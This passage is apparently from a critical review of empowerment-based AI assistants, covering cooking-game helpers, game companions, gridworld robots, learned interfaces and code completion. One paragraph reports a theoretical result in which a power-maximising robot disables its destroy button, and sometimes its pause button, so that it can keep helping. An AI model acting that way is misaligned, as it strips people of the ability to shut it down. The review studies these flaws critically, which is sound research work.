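The largest percentage gain, in Coordination Ring, is also the smallest in practice. Studies of Overcooked commonly award 20 points per soup. The paper doesn't state its own value, but if it used 20 and counted only deliveries, the team in Coordination Ring served an average of 0.42 soups per episode with ESR and 0.30 with the random assistant. That is about one extra soup every eight episodes, and at least 58% of the episodes with ESR would have ended with no soup served. In Cramped Room, the corresponding averages are 4.6 and 3.5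 soups.

These scores all seem to come from the same simulated human that the assistant trained with. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a stricter test in the same game. It trains its assistant with one population of simulated partners, tests it with a separate one, and also includes human participants. Myers and colleagues used no human participants, which they list as a limitation. Their results therefore can't show whether the assistant learned to help people in general or only adapted to one program's habits.

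### Helpers that were worse than random

Myers and colleagues write that AvE "performs no better than a random controller". This fits the results in Coordination Ring, where the two scores are within half a standard error of each other, but greatly understates how badly AvE did in Cramped Room. The team there scored 69.26 with an assistant that acted at random and 5.13 with AvE, which is 93% less. Reward inference also did badly in Cramped Room, scoring 43% less than the random assistant. In Asymmetric Advantages, AvE scored 38% less than the random assistant.

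The small standard errors suggest that the failures in Cramped Room were systematic. Reward inference scored 39.24 with a standard error of only 0.35, so its training runs must have produced assistants that performed almost equally badly.

The paper doesn't report what these assistants did, so any explanation is a guess. An obvious one is that they stood in the way. On the standard map of Cramped Room, a player can use the pot from only one of the six floor cells, reach the dishes from only one other, and reach the serving point from only a third. A partner that stays on any of these three cells and does nothing prevents every delivery, so one that stopped on a random cell and never moved again would have a 50% chance of reducing the score to zero. The random assistant eventually moves off, which could be enough to explain why it did so much better.

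AvE's reward might encourage this. If it measures how widely the user could move, it would be higher when the assistant stands in a corner than in the middle of the room, where it restricts the user's movement more. But two of the four corners are the cells next to the dishes and the serving point, so the assistant could give the user the most room to move while making it impossible to serve soup.

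Standing in the way can't fully explain AvE's poor results, because it also did worse than random in Asymmetric Advantages, where the players have separate areas and can't block each other's path. The assistant could still have interfered there through the shared pots, for example by taking finished soup and never serving it. Or it may have done nothing, in which case a random partner might have helped more over a whole episode by occasionally dropping an onion into a pot.

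A run with no assistant would have helped show whether AvE was harmful or just unhelpful. If the simulated human earns about 37 points alone in Asymmetric Advantages, AvE was probably useless but harmless, and the random assistant was helping by accident. If it earns 59 alone, AvE lowered the team's score by more than a third. The missing baseline matters for ESR too, because a partner in a six-cell room can easily get in the way, and 91 points might be less than the simulated human would have earned alone. The table shows that ESR did better than the other assistants, but it doesn't establish that the user was better off with an assistant.

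### Following the user to an empty pot

Myers and colleagues illustrate what ESR learned with a sequence from Coordination Ring in which one pot is nearly full and the other is empty. The assistant waits until the simulated human puts an onion in the empty pot, then adds another to that pot rather than the nearly full one. They explain that ESR follows the user's lead because it maximises the impact of the user's actions.

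This fits the objective. If the assistant always tops up the nearly full pot, the result is the same whatever the user does, so it carries no information about the user's choice. If the assistant adds its onion to the pot the user chose, the user's choice determines where two onions end up instead of one. The choice may then affect the kitchen for longer, which matters because ESR measures influence at a random later time. The second onion doesn't necessarily add information, since the first already shows which pot the user chose.

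It is less clear that following the user helped with the task. Suppose the nearly full pot holds two onions. If the user and the assistant each add one to the empty pot, both pots hold two and neither is cooking. If the assistant had used the nearly full pot, that soup would have started cooking immediately, and the user's pot would have held one onion. Either way, two more onions would get both soups started. But following the user delays the first soup, and the assistant also spends time waiting. The lost time could matter because most episodes may end before anyone serves a soup.

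Someone who deliberately starts a second pot might want a helper to join in, or might equally expect the helper to finish the first pot, as people often divide work in a kitchen. ESR's reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Copying the user can support a plan, but if the user had gone to the empty pot by accident, it would have made the mistake worse.

The behaviour also looks much like a simple form of goal inference, since the assistant sees which pot the user chooses and then works on that pot. The commentary *empowerment assistance* (2025) argues more generally that an assistant can't learn to raise the information in a person's actions without absorbing a model of that person, so ESR builds the model into its behaviour through practice instead of computing it explicitly. That seems right, and it makes "without inferring rewards" a narrower claim than it sounds. ESR doesn't need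 a designer to write down possible goals or a model of how people pursue them, but the trained assistant may still respond to clues about what the user wants.

This is one selected sequence, and Myers and colleagues don't report how often the assistant followed the user, how long it waited, or whether the team served more soup when it did. A simple test would compare ESR with an assistant programmed to top up whichever pot is closest to full.

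### How good the cooking scores are

The best comparison would be with an assistant trained directly on the team's score, alongside the same simulated human. The software provided this score, but the table doesn't include such an assistant. Other researchers train partners this way, and *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* also tests its partners with a behaviour-cloned player, which is close to the set-up here.

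Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) awards 20 points per soup and, in training, adds 3 points for intermediate steps such as picking up an onion or putting it in a pot. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses the same five standard kitchens but awards 1 point per dish and runs each episode for 1,000 steps. Five deliveries would therefore earn 100 points in the first paper, before any training bonus, and 5 in the second. Myers and colleagues specify the episode length and the points per soup only in their released code.

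The cooking time gives a rough upper limit on the score. If an episode lasts 400 steps, which is common for this game, and a soup takes 20 steps to cook, the single pot in Cramped Room can't produce more than 20 soups, or 400 points. No team could reach that limit, because filling and emptying the pot also takes time, but ESR's team earned less than a quarter of it, which suggests it had plenty of room to improve. The cloned player may have caused part of the shortfall, but measuring how much would require a comparison with an assistant trained on the true score.

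### Later work on ESR

Two later papers extend the idea behind ESR. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies it to text, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds bystanders. The commentary *empowerment assistance* stays with the original method and runs no new experiments, but it finds what looks like a gap in the proof that links effective empowerment to reward.

The proof first shows that a person's choice of action can carry at most (β ÷ e)² of information about what they want, where β measures how reliably they choose the better action. It then multiplies β ÷ e by an expected reward before squaring. That reward can't exceed 1, so the multiplication can only lower the limit. According to the commentary, nothing in the earlier step justifies a lower limit.

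A small example supports the objection. Suppose a person is equally likely to want left or right, the wanted action earns 1, the other earns 0, and β is 1. The person picks the wanted action 73% of the time, so the action carries 0.111 natural units of information about what they want. This is within the original limit of 0.135 but exceeds the lower one, which is (0.73 ÷ 2.718)², or 0.072.

This doesn't disprove the theorem, which applies only to very long horizons. But the published proof needs a different argument at that step.

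## Game companions and helpers that widen another agent's options

AvE and ESR reward an assistant only for the user's empowerment. A companion character in a video game also has to stay alive and stay close enough to be useful. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, tried to get all of this from one formula. (An NPC, or non-player character, is a game character that software controls.)

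### A companion that also protects itself

They call their objective coupled empowerment. On each turn, the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

Of the three terms, the first and last are the companion's and the player's empowerment over what they themselves will later perceive. The second, transfer empowerment, measures how much information the companion's actions can carry about what the player will later perceive. It is high when the companion is well placed to affect the player, whether by helping or harming. The companion recalculates all three terms every turn, looking two moves ahead, and does not learn.

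The test game is a simple dungeon crawler. The player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies, and each can take a step, shoot straight ahead or do nothing. Enemies always chase or shoot the player or the companion, whichever is nearer. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion has a reason to protect the player even without an explicit rule to do so.

Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights by experiment and report how some behaviours depend on them:

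| Situation | What the companion did | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is about to shoot the player | Killed the enemy | Any positive weight on the player's empowerment |
| The player leaves the room through a corridor | Followed | Transfer weight of at least 0.3, others at their defaults |
| Both are under attack, and the player would survive a hit | Saved itself first, then killed the player's attacker | Defaults |
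| Both are under attack, and the next hit would kill the player | Sacrificed itself to save the player | Defaults, or a player weight above 0.5 |

When the player's empowerment had zero weight, the companion ignored the threat to the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues say this is because the companion then has no access to what the player perceives. That explanation works only if the weight on transfer empowerment is also zero, because transfer empowerment depends on the player's perception too and should vanish when the player dies.

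A character in a narrow corridor can't step sideways, so the companion's own empowerment is low there, and that term alone would keep it in the middle of the room. Transfer empowerment makes it follow the player into the corridor, but the default weight of 0.3 is the lowest at which the researchers report this, so a lower weight might not be enough.

The companion mostly avoided blocking the player. A companion directly beside the player takes away one of the player's moves, which lowers the player's empowerment, so it preferred the diagonal cells, where it was close without blocking a move.

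At first, the companion protected the player only if its lookahead was longer than the player's remaining health. A wounded character could do everything a healthy one could, so losing a health point didn't reduce the player's empowerment unless it was the last one. The researchers added noise that makes a wounded character's actions fail more often. At one health point out of four, three in four actions have no effect, so preventing injuries, and not only deaths, now preserves the player's empowerment.

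The companion could also flee from the player it was supposed to support. It treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it avoided the player's line of fire. The fix was to make it ignore player actions that would probably kill it. The companion therefore needed an assumption about how the player would behave, even though it never estimated the player's goal.

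This evidence is entirely qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues watched the companion in scenarios they had designed, and changed the formula when the companion misbehaved. They don't say who or what controlled the player, and they left studying how people experience the companion for future work. A rescue benefits the player regardless of the companion's own score, but nobody measured how often rescues succeed or whether players finish more levels.

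The formula may have the most trouble with finishing a level. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), reverses the player term to create enemies that lower the player's empowerment. It also notes that, for the companion version to work well, progress towards the goal has to bring the player more options and influence. Collecting a better weapon meets that condition, but reaching an exit that ends the game doesn't, because the player can't do anything afterwards. None of the scenarios tested whether the companion would let the player leave.

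### Rewarding a helper for another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, gave their helper no stake in its own survival. It learns to increase the choices of another agent, called the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. They define choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps.
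- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's later state, given the helper's actions.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Conditioning on the helper's actions matters in entropic choice because a helper could otherwise raise the score by pushing the leader around at random. Once those actions are known, any uncertainty left in a world without chance comes from the leader, so entropic choice equals the information that the leader's actions carry about where the leader ends up. It is therefore closely related to the effective empowerment that ESR later estimated. But it has no term for chance, so it would overestimate the leader's options on the icy patch, as the variance proxy did.

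Immediate choice is the easiest measure to compute and the furthest from empowerment, because it ignores what the actions do. A leader that picks at random among five actions scores the maximum of 2.32 bits, even in a locked cell where none of the actions moves it.

In one gridworld task, a door that only the helper can operate blocks the leader's way. In a foraging task, the leader needs the helper's cooperation to collect food. Another task is a game of tag. The leader in these experiments was a trained program, not a person. Franzmeyer and colleagues scored the help by the leader's reward rather than by the choices available to it.

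The researchers also trained helpers directly on the leader's true reward, a comparison that the published ESR results in the cooking game don't include. Helpers trained to increase the leader's choices performed about as well as those explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better.

The helpers trained to widen the leader's choices sometimes did better than the helper trained on the leader's true reward. If success is measured by that reward, this can only happen when the true-reward helper hasn't learned the best policy. Its reward probably came too rarely to learn from easily, whereas a measure of choice gives feedback at every step. If so, the comparison shows that choice is a good training signal when training is limited, but not that it is a better objective than the leader's own goal.

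### How a short horizon makes a helper block the way

In a task with a dead-end corridor, Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper blocked the corridor when its horizon was short. This is the conflict described earlier for a goal inside a narrow tunnel, and a longer horizon can remove it. Suppose a corridor three cells long opens off the middle of one side of a 5-by-5 room, and the helper counts the cells the leader can reach:

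| Leader's position | Within 2 steps | Within 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, at the open mouth of the corridor | 11 | 28 |
| At the closed end of the corridor | 3 | 28 |
| In the room, with the corridor blocked | 9 | 25 |

With a two-step horizon, the counts of reachable cells match the tunnel's, and a helper that plans ahead does better by keeping the leader out of the corridor. With a 12-step horizon, the leader can get back out and reach any cell in the room, so entering the corridor doesn't reduce its options. Blocking the corridor now removes three cells from the leader's reach, so the helper does better by leaving it open.

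A longer horizon doesn't always solve the problem. A leader in a large open space outside the corridor can reach more cells than one at the closed end, even over 12 steps. Looking further ahead also doesn't help when the leader can never come back, as in the lander game. The right horizon therefore depends on the map, and a helper that behaves well in one building could block doorways in a larger one.

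### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Choice and empowerment both ignore whether people get the outcome they intended. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring the goal back without guessing which one a person has. Their robot considers every possible goal and estimates V, the probability that the person would attain that goal if they wanted it. The person's power, in bits, is

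W = log₂ of the sum of V^ζ over all possible goals

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how heavily the metric penalises unreliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, equal to their empowerment, but the two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. The table gives both measures for cases from earlier sections, treating each final position as a possible goal.

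| Situation | Empowerment | Power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor, left or right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Slippery corridor, each step goes the right way 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Left and right swapped 90% of the time, and the person doesn't adapt | 0.53 bits | −5.64 bits |
| Ice, 11 positions reached purely by chance | 0 bits | −3.46 bits |

In the slippery corridor, each of the two goals contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The sum is 1.62, and log₂ 1.62 is 0.70. With the directions swapped, each goal contributes only 0.1², or 0.01. An assistant that maximises power would therefore avoid both the swapped controls and the ice.

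This improvement requires the robot to have a model of how people pursue goals, including their habits, how reliably they choose the better action and what they expect others to do. The third row gets its low score only if the model predicts that the person will keep choosing the wrong direction. A model that assumed perfect rationality would predict that the person swaps their actions, and would give 0.70 bits. Du and colleagues chose empowerment partly to avoid depending on a model of how people pursue goals.

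The robot's reward differs from W. With one person and the experiment's settings, it is −1 ÷ X^1.1, where X is the sum inside the logarithm. If opening a door raises the number of cells someone can reliably reach from 4 to 12, the reward rises from about −0.22 to −0.06. Another 12 cells would add only about 0.03. The robot therefore has a much stronger reason to free someone with few options than to keep adding options after that.

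Heitzig and Potham designed this shape for several people, so that the robot wouldn't concentrate power among a few of them, but the 2025 experiment has only one person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds its objective in similar layers, from a person's ability to attain each goal up to everyone's power across time.

### The key and the door

In Heitzig and Potham's gridworld, a simulated human's goal is a green square behind a locked door that the human can't open. The robot doesn't know about the green square and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

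Training has two phases, both using tabular Q-learning. In the first, the simulated human learns to reach each possible goal, with extra reward for getting closer. In the second, the robot learns, using the model of the human from the first phase to calculate its reward.

The researchers trained the robot five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the doorway so that the human could pass. Moving aside raised the robot's reward because it gave the human access to the cells beyond, whether or not the human wanted to go there.

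Five successes are encouraging but too few to show how reliable the method is. A training procedure that failed 45% of the time would still produce five successes in a row about one time in twenty. The robot also received an exploration bonus that started at 50 and faded during training. This bonus was initially large compared with the ordinary reward, which is between −1 and 0 per step once the human can reliably reach at least one cell. The bonus doesn't reveal the solution, but the robot might have found the key much less often without it.

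Heitzig and Potham count a run as a success if the robot carries out the expected sequence. They don't report how often the simulated human reached the green square or how long it took. Opening the door and clearing the path clearly helps the human, so the result shows more than a rise in the robot's own score, but it doesn't measure task success. The simulated human is also the same program that the robot's reward is based on, so the robot never had to help someone it had modelled wrongly.

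The experiment also didn't compare the method with any other, and the task wouldn't have distinguished this metric from simpler ones. Unlocking a door increases the number of reachable cells, their variance, the human's empowerment and the number of attainable goals. A better test would include swapped controls or an icy floor, where the metrics give different results.

### Predictions that nobody has run

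Heitzig and Potham also work out on paper what their robot would do in other situations. Some of the results are forms of interference.

If the robot can choose how many options to offer, the best number is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. The paper presents this as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But with β at 3 and ζ at 2, the robot would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the one they wanted only 53% of the time. With two options, they would get it right 95% of the time. The robot offers 19 because the extra goals outweigh the mistakes in the sum it maximizes. A person who has to live with those mistakes may well prefer fewer options.

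The robot would also ask people to confirm orders. In an example where the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice before acting. By the paper's formula, the first confirmation raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 90% to 98.4%, after a small discount for delay. The second requires another answer from the person but raises the chance only to 98.8%.

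In another calculation, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working, because the person gains an option and can restart the robot later. But if the person's power without the robot is low enough, it disables the pause button too. It usually disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help again. In the main example, the robot assumes a 1% chance at each opportunity that the person will use the destroy button, which is enough for it to keep that button disabled however well the person could manage alone. The gridworld contained neither button, so the five successful runs don't test whether a trained robot would let the person switch it off.

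## Further studies with human participants: learned interfaces and code completion

In two more studies, people worked with systems trained on objectives related to empowerment. One system translates a person's movements into commands for a machine, and the other suggests the next piece of a computer program.

### Learning an interface without knowing the task

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, consider people who can only control a machine through indirect signals, such as someone with a motor impairment who steers a robot arm with their eyes. An interface has to turn those signals into actions, and designers usually train it by asking the user to make known movements or rate the results. MIMI, the paper's method, requires neither and has no access to the task. It uses only the user's signals and the machine's state before and after each one.

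The training loop works as follows:

1. Start with a random mapping from signals to actions.
2. Let the user attempt their own task with it for ten episodes.
3. Train a small network to tell real combinations of signal and state change from combinations with a randomly drawn signal. The better it can tell them apart, the higher the mapping's score.
4. Use all the scores so far to choose the next mapping to try, and go back to step 2.

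The score estimates the mutual information between the user's signal X and the states before and after it, S and S′. It has two parts:

I(X; S, S′) = I(X; S′ | S) + I(S; X)

The first part is essentially effective empowerment one step ahead. It can't distinguish a good interface from a scrambled one, because each key on a keyboard still produces a different letter after the letters are shuffled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this as a one-step case of their result about swapped goals and outcomes.

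Reddy and colleagues added the second part to favour interfaces that people find intuitive. It is high when a person's signals vary overall but are consistent in any given state. They assume that a confusing interface makes people guess or try one signal after another, which makes their signals noisier.

MIMI's score treats predictable people differently from effective empowerment. Suppose someone divides their time equally between two rooms and always presses left in one and right in the other. Their effective empowerment is zero because the room already determines which key they will press, but MIMI's score can still be 1 bit.

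However, adding the two parts cancels the penalty for noise:

[H(X | S) − H(X | S, S′)] + [H(X) − H(X | S)] = H(X) − H(X | S, S′)

The noise in each state, H(X | S), cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On a keyboard, the letter on the screen shows which key the user pressed, so the last term is zero and the score measures only the variety of keys pressed. Someone typing English normally would score about 4.2 bits. Someone so confused by a shuffled keyboard that they hit all 26 letters equally often would score 4.7 bits.

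Noise does lower the score when many signals have the same effect, as with eye gaze or hand gestures. If a user always makes the same gesture to go up, an observer can work out the gesture from the movement, but not if the user tries five different gestures. For one-to-one mappings, though, the derivation doesn't show why a high score should mean an intuitive interface, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

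### Twelve people with a rotated mouse

In the main experiment, 12 people moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to a random target. The position of the mouse set the cursor's velocity, and the interface rotated the direction by a fixed angle. MIMI had to find a good angle.

Each participant used five random angles in one phase and up to 30 angles chosen by MIMI in the other, with ten episodes per angle. Reddy and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the phases. They measured the average distance between the cursor and the target during an episode, and don't report success rates.

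After less than 30 minutes of training with MIMI, participants ended up much closer to the target on average than with random angles, and approached the performance of a program that always moves straight there. MIMI's phase was up to six times as long as the random one, so some of the improvement could come from practice. But practice alone wouldn't explain why the search usually settled on an angle of about 0 degrees, which works like a normal mouse, or about 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. Across participants and interfaces, the score correlated closely with performance (rank correlation 0.87).

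It isn't obvious why the score worked here, since a rotation is a one-to-one mapping like the shuffled keyboard. The edges of the screen may partly explain it. Reddy and colleagues report that people struggling with a rotation sometimes got stuck there, and a cursor that can't move reveals little about what the user is doing with the mouse.

The 180-degree result shows that the method can settle on a mapping nobody would have asked for, as long as people can adapt to it. Participants seem to have adapted easily. One wrote that they imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. Another found angles near 90 or 270 degrees harder to control than those near 0 or 180.

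This search was easy because it had only one parameter, an angle, and two good values, 0 and 180 degrees. The first five angles in MIMI's phase were random, and five random angles have about a 70% chance of including at least one within 20 degrees of a good value. MIMI had therefore often tried a good angle before the search began and only needed to identify it.

Participants' ratings are weaker evidence. On a seven-point scale, they rated MIMI 4.92 for feeling in control, against 4.08 for the random interfaces, and 4.75 against 4.17 for responding as they expected. Neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was in whether the system improved over time (5.83 against 3.33), which is unsurprising because the random interfaces could not improve.

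The search also hindered participants, because they had to relearn the controls with every new angle. One participant reported losing focus after a particularly easy block and then finding the harder ones more difficult.

### Hand gestures and older recordings

Reddy and colleagues also used MIMI to learn hand-gesture controls for the lunar lander game. The only user was the paper's first author, whom they describe as an expert. A webcam measured the distances from the thumb to the four other fingertips, and the interface converted these four numbers into two thrust commands, using eight adjustable parameters.

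Early mappings required uncomfortable hand positions, never fired the side thrusters, or switched abruptly between actions after a small movement. After 200 episodes, the user could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. The paper plots the success rate over three training runs but doesn't compare it with a hand-designed mapping. The final mapping still couldn't fire the left thruster without the main engine, so the user alternated between firing those two together and firing the right thruster alone.

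To test whether the score also works for interfaces that MIMI hadn't designed, the researchers applied it to about 540,000 time steps of recordings from four earlier studies. People in these studies had used eye gaze to type or to control a simulated robot arm, or had flown the lander with a keyboard. The score predicted task reward in four of the five datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, so it predicted reward much less closely than in the mouse experiment.

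One set of recordings came from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which the copilot overrides commands that would make the lander crash. At first, the score had a strong negative correlation with task reward. The copilot reduced the pilot's influence over the next moment by ignoring many commands, but it increased the pilot's influence over where the craft ended up by keeping it in the air. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues measured information about the state up to 1,000 steps later.

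A count of overrides therefore isn't enough to show whether a copilot has taken control away from someone. MIMI is supposed to work without the true task reward, but the researchers found that they needed a longer horizon by comparing MIMI's score with that reward. They say the main limit on the method's generality is the need to know the right timescale in advance.

### Writing the predictable part of a program

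Code completion assistants can interfere in a more familiar way, by suggesting a large block of code that the programmer accepts and then has to fix where the assistant guessed wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, aims to reduce this by training an assistant to write only predictable code and then stop.

Their method, Empower, fine-tunes a language model, a program that writes text one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) It builds each training example as follows:

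1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the next token, given the code before the cut.
3. Add the following token and multiply the probabilities together. Repeat for longer and longer pieces.
4. Keep the longest piece whose total probability stays above a limit of 2^−η, where η is a number chosen by the designer.
5. Train the assistant to write that piece and then stop.

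In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, which puts the limit at about 80%. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 50%. The first four have a combined probability of 84%, and the fifth would reduce this to 42%, so the training example ends after the fourth. The fifth might be where the programmer chooses between two ways of solving the problem.

The researchers calculate these limits before training. The assistant doesn't check any probabilities during use, so it has to learn from the examples when to stop.

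The rule can also stop where there is no real choice, because small uncertainties add up. If every token is 99% certain, their combined probability falls below 80% after 22 tokens. The rule can also continue through a real choice if the limit is low enough. With human participants, the researchers set η = 4, a limit of about 6%. A completion could then include three even choices between two options, since their combined probability is 12.5%. The claim that the assistant leaves decisions to the programmer therefore fits the simulated version much better than the one people used.

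### How far this is from empowerment

To approximate effective empowerment, Empower uses the upper limit described earlier, the uncertainty about the programmer's next token, instead of the information that token carries about the text that follows. It estimates this uncertainty from a single example, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gave to the token the programmer wrote.

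An estimate from one example is noisy. If a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, but the estimate would be 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits otherwise.

The upper limit also removes the distinction between important and trivial choices. If a programmer is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "sum", the choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as an even choice between two algorithms. Measuring the information itself wouldn't help, because Ellis and colleagues look only one step ahead. A typed token stays in the program, so the next state always includes it, and the information equals the uncertainty.

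In practice, Empower measures how predictable the text is. Unlike ESR, Myers and colleagues' earlier method, it does not reward the assistant for increasing the effect of the user's actions. It relies on the assumption that the user's next contribution will matter more once the assistant has written the predictable part. That assumption is often reasonable, but the training does not test it.

### Simulated programmers

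Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with larger language models simulating the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens, for at most 50 turns. The alternatives to Empower included untrained assistants, some with a limit on suggestion length, and assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length.

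The table gives the share of problems solved and the share of suggestions accepted. "Best alternative" is the highest figure in the published tables for any other assistant that used the same base model.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant's base model | Solved: Empower | Solved: best alternative | Accepted: Empower | Accepted: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
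| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 59.7% |

Empower solved the most problems in every row, but its lead in the fifth is too small to mean much, given standard errors of about two points. It led less consistently in acceptance rate. With the Llama programmer, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had more of its suggestions accepted than Empower did but solved fewer problems.

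High acceptance is therefore not enough to show that an assistant is helping, and the researchers also used a score that accounts for effort. A failed program scores zero, and a correct one scores 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). If the programmer read 400 suggested tokens and wrote 200, a correct program would score 0.87. Empower also had the highest average on this score in every row.

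The 2025 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims in its abstract an average increase of 192% in problems solved over a trained baseline, but its tables don't seem to support an average that high. With the Gemma programmer, the increases over the assistant trained on 20-token completions are 151%, 107% and 93%, which average 117%. The largest increase over any trained baseline in either table is about 191%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version no longer includes the claim.

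The tables also have no row for a programmer working alone. The simulated programmers were much larger models than their assistants, so they might have solved more problems without help. They couldn't delete anything, including bugs they had accepted, so the simulation can't measure how much text a user would have to undo.

The model that later played the programmer also wrote the programs used for training, so these didn't come from people either. They were solutions to 4,138 problems. Empower therefore learned what was predictable about the programmer it would be helping, although the trained baselines had this advantage too.

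### Eighteen human programmers

The user study compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, using Llama-3.1-8B for both. Eighteen people each worked on a Python simulation of either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked on it alone for up to 25 minutes, then with each assistant for up to 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

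Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice. The paper reports p = 0.015, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 94%, so most programmers would probably prefer Empower in this comparison, but the size of the majority is very uncertain. Eleven of the 18 (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

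The editor also recorded what people did with the suggestions:

| Per participant or suggestion | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown to each person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, but by less than two percentage points, and they rejected or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. The simulated Gemma programmer, instructed to accept anything useful and free of bugs, had accepted 67% of the suggestions from an Empower assistant built on the same base model. The two Empower assistants used different limits, but the gap suggests that the simulated programmer predicted people's responses poorly.

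The reported p-value for acceptance, 0.0002, may also be too small. Treating all the suggestions as independent gives roughly that figure, but suggestions shown to the same person are not independent, and only 18 people took part.

### Was it the method or the shorter suggestions?

Participants deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, and 17 of the 18 said they had to delete its work less often than the other assistant's. This is the study's most direct evidence about interference. But Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter, so there was less to delete. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other assistant.

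On the same assumption, the average participant kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from the untrained assistant. The untrained assistant may therefore have contributed more text that people used, but they had to read and reject about 310 of its suggestions, compared with 190 of Empower's. These calculations are rough, since people may have been more willing to accept short suggestions, but they suggest that participants liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less.

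A simple length limit might have had the same effect. Empower's suggestions averaged about 11 tokens if the untrained assistant usually used its full 20, so an untrained assistant limited to ten would have been a much closer comparison. The researchers had tested that assistant in simulation, but they chose the 20-token version for the study because pilot participants tended to prefer it. The study shows that people preferred a trained assistant with short suggestions to an untrained one with longer suggestions, but it can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from those of brevity and training.

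The recorded sessions offer some support for the researchers' explanation. Their project page for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* shows both assistants helping with the lava problem, and they report that the untrained one often made wrong assumptions about the user's intent. Like the lander clips, these recordings are selected examples.

The paper also doesn't report how many participants solved their problem with either assistant or how long they took, so we can't tell from the study whether Empower helped them program better. Success rates would have been hard to interpret anyway, because everyone had already spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem. That preparation probably made bad suggestions easier to spot. The study also didn't test the assistants on problems that were new to participants, where a plausible but wrong suggestion might do more harm.

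Preference is an especially uncertain measure for an assistant that is supposed to leave people in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which responses people will like. The model sometimes favoured responses that could disempower the user over alternatives that wouldn't. The paper suggests that this may be because people tend to favour such responses in the short term. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering responses, so it can't show how common the problem is. The result is still a reason not to treat a preference after 15 minutes as evidence of greater control.

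In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) propose using empowerment to evaluate language model agents without specifying a goal. According to Ellis and colleagues, Song and colleagues found that effective empowerment correlated highly with performance on web tasks. But this metric measures the agent's own influence, which could grow while the user's shrinks.

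Ellis and colleagues tested Empower only on competitive programming problems, and they note that real code often differs in style and difficulty. They also propose extending the method to agents that predict what a user would do and do it automatically. Mistakes would probably be more serious there, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, but the agent's user would have to notice and reverse an action already taken.

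## When helping one person blocks another

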